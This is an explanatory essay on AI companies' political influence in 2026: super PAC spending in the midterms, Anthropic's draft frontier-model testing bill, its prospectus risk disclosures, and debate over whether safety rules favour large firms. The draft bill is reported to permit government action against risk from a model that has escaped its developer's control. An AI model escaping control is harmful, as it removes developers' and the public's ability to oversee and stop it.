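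A pre-emption law needs votes from both parties. LawAI, a research institute, calculated before the 2026 elections that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill. Each side therefore had a reason to help elect sympathetic candidates from both parties.

They did so mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Most of the money came from two networks.

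| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

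Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture-capital firm, and a single law with light requirements would suit the start-ups it invests in. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations do not show what OpenAI wanted. The company had publicly supported the RAISE Act.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. The gift could still help election campaigns indirectly, because a nonprofit that receives money for policy work may need less from other donors, who can then give more to campaigns.

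The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City in June 2026. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for and against him, about 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries. Stan's figures imply a slightly higher total for the race. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

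The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

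Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The results don't measure public support for pre-emption, though. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success in winning Congress to anger about data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. A voter who disliked a nearby data centre might have had no opinion about whether Congress or California should regulate frontier models.

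Another reason counting victories can mislead is that cryptocurrency committees raised their success rate by backing candidates who were almost certain to win, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Such donations change few results, but they may make a winner more willing to meet the donor. Total spending can mislead too, because the widely quoted $250 million for the 2026 elections combines cryptocurrency and AI, and cryptocurrency committees spent $170 million of it.

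As of early December, the money had made AI regulation a prominent campaign issue, but Congress had not passed a pre-emption law, and neither network had won the federal law it wanted.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal for testing frontier models. In an accompanying essay, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's policy proposals. Anthropic later turned the testing proposal into a confidential bill, which Politico published on 16 October.

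The draft accepted outside evaluation but made it hard for the government to stop a model. Under the terms Politico reported, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

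Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court deciding whether to block a model would give no special weight to the opinion of the government or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

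Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected the unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The bill would also have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and it would not have let the Commerce Department set stricter standards later. Anthropic had helped pass some of those state laws and was seeking stronger ones elsewhere.

The profit motive explains this draft better than it explains any of the companies' other proposals. The draft would have required audits, which a large developer can easily afford, and would have made a costly delay unlikely. But Hashim considers it better than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on the dangers of automated research, and those provisions would have bound Anthropic too.

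Hashim attributes the draft's weaknesses to fear of the government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. This experience gives Anthropic good reason to want a judge to check an official's power to shut down its product.

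The dispute cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2024, when Anthropic had no such quarrel with the government, it also wanted to limit penalties imposed before any harm occurs. It may sincerely believe that courts and liability work better than officials' predictions, or it may have wanted to protect its releases all along, and the draft is consistent with either.

Anthropic's accounts of its draft bill changed as criticism grew. In October a spokesperson said that the draft represented proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, then explained that a few congressional offices had asked what the proposals would look like as a bill (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).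 He said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws.

In December Amodei went further, saying the text was not even a first draft of a full bill. He accepted responsibility for its broad wording on state laws and for presenting it in a form that people could mistake for a finished proposal. He also said he had not read it, because the company was not seriously trying to pass it.

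His explanation is plausible, since congressional staff often ask interested groups for legal text. But staff also copy such text, so a weak draft from the company best known for safety could lead legislators to think they could not demand as much. Critics on social media asked why the head of a private company was designing national law at all.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares has to describe its risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page prospectus. They include the conflict with the Pentagon, possible nationalisation, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology itself. The warnings are weak evidence of sincerity, because a cautious lawyer would include them even if the executives thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

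The passages on pacing are more informative. In them, Mowshowitz finds the condition that the whole industry must slow down too, an offer to accept evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to competitors if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic had already said it would slow down only if the whole industry did, so on this point it told legislators and investors the same thing.

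Critics have suggested that the safety campaign was a way to sell shares, since Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing three days before its June paper on a pause. Analysts at Fudan University argue that a reputation for safety sets the company apart from its competitors and may raise its value. They add that the paper's figures on how fast Claude does research also served as advertising for it.

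The timing fits this explanation, but Anthropic gave cautious support to SB 1047 almost two years before it filed, and Amodei called for federal regulation again on 30 November 2026, when the shares were already trading. The shares rose sharply that day (Nitzberg, 2026, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*), though a single day's price can rise for many reasons. The prospect of a share sale may have affected how and when Anthropic presented its views, but it does not explain well why Anthropic held them.

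### The charge that safety rules protect large companies

David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would suppress cheaper open-source models. Altman has called the company's approach "fear-based marketing". Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, asked whether Anthropic wanted a pause to freeze the market while it was ahead or to gain time to develop its own products. After Amodei's post in December, some commentators repeated the charge that he wanted to restrict open models because they threatened his business.

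The charge is somewhat plausible, since fixed costs can drive out small developers, and duties to monitor users or withdraw a model would burden publishers of open weights far more than Anthropic.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is difficult to reconcile with the simple charge that strict rules mainly protect large developers. Amodei recalled that the large companies disliked the bill far more than they dislike most legislation. Critics can answer that Anthropic hoped to gain on its large rivals as well as on start-ups, because it had already invested more in safety. That argument is harder to refute, but critics who make it also concede that the rules would have made other companies take more care.

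Defenders also point to revenue thresholds like the one in SB 53, which exempt start-ups from the heaviest duties. Thresholds are a weaker response to the complaint about open-weight models, since large companies can publish those too.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence that it will sometimes give up revenue for a principle. The company said in its lawsuit that the government's response could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Fudan's analysts think the refusal also strengthened its brand, but it would have been a very expensive gamble for a company interested only in profit. The refusal is less direct evidence about frontier research, because the dispute concerned surveillance and weapons.

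Support for a law can also come from both belief and profit. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in 1983 with the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. The bootleggers' motive did not make the Baptists wrong. A security rule that would stop a foreign government from stealing Heron's weights is useful even if Heron's developer supports it to burden a competitor. A legislator who suspects such a motive has reason to look closely at the thresholds and exemptions, because those are the parts of a law that a company can most easily shape to its advantage.

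### Why motives are hard to establish

American companies must report each quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discussed. They don't have to say what they wanted changed, how much they spent on each bill or why they lobbied, so a report that lists the FRONTIER Act could come from a company that wants it stronger, weaker or abandoned.

Election records have different gaps. Super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit that gives them money may not have to name its own donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports Sledge's finding that Leading the Future paid out more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules by hiding the money's final recipients.

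Public filings also miss much of the influence that matters. Amodei's work on alternative versions of SB 1047 became widely known only when he described it two years later. Joint letters from trade associations obscure members' views by giving one position for companies that may disagree. An association that asks for a delay can include both a small software vendor that mainly needs guidance and a car maker that wants to avoid a second safety assessment.

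Few studies link AI companies' margins to their positions on particular laws. Such a link would be hard to establish because only a few companies build frontier models, and they differ in their products, owners, founders and relations with the government as well as in their margins. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar gross margins but differ in most of these other ways, so comparing them can show that margin is not the only influence on their positions, but cannot show which other influence matters most.

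Following one company while its finances change would be more informative. Cursor's gross margin, for example, went from negative to positive during 2026. If Cursor had publicly opposed a rule that added to the cost of every answer, then dropped its opposition once it could afford the rule, that would be good evidence that margins matter. Researchers would need the company's position on the same rule before and after the change, which companies rarely publish.
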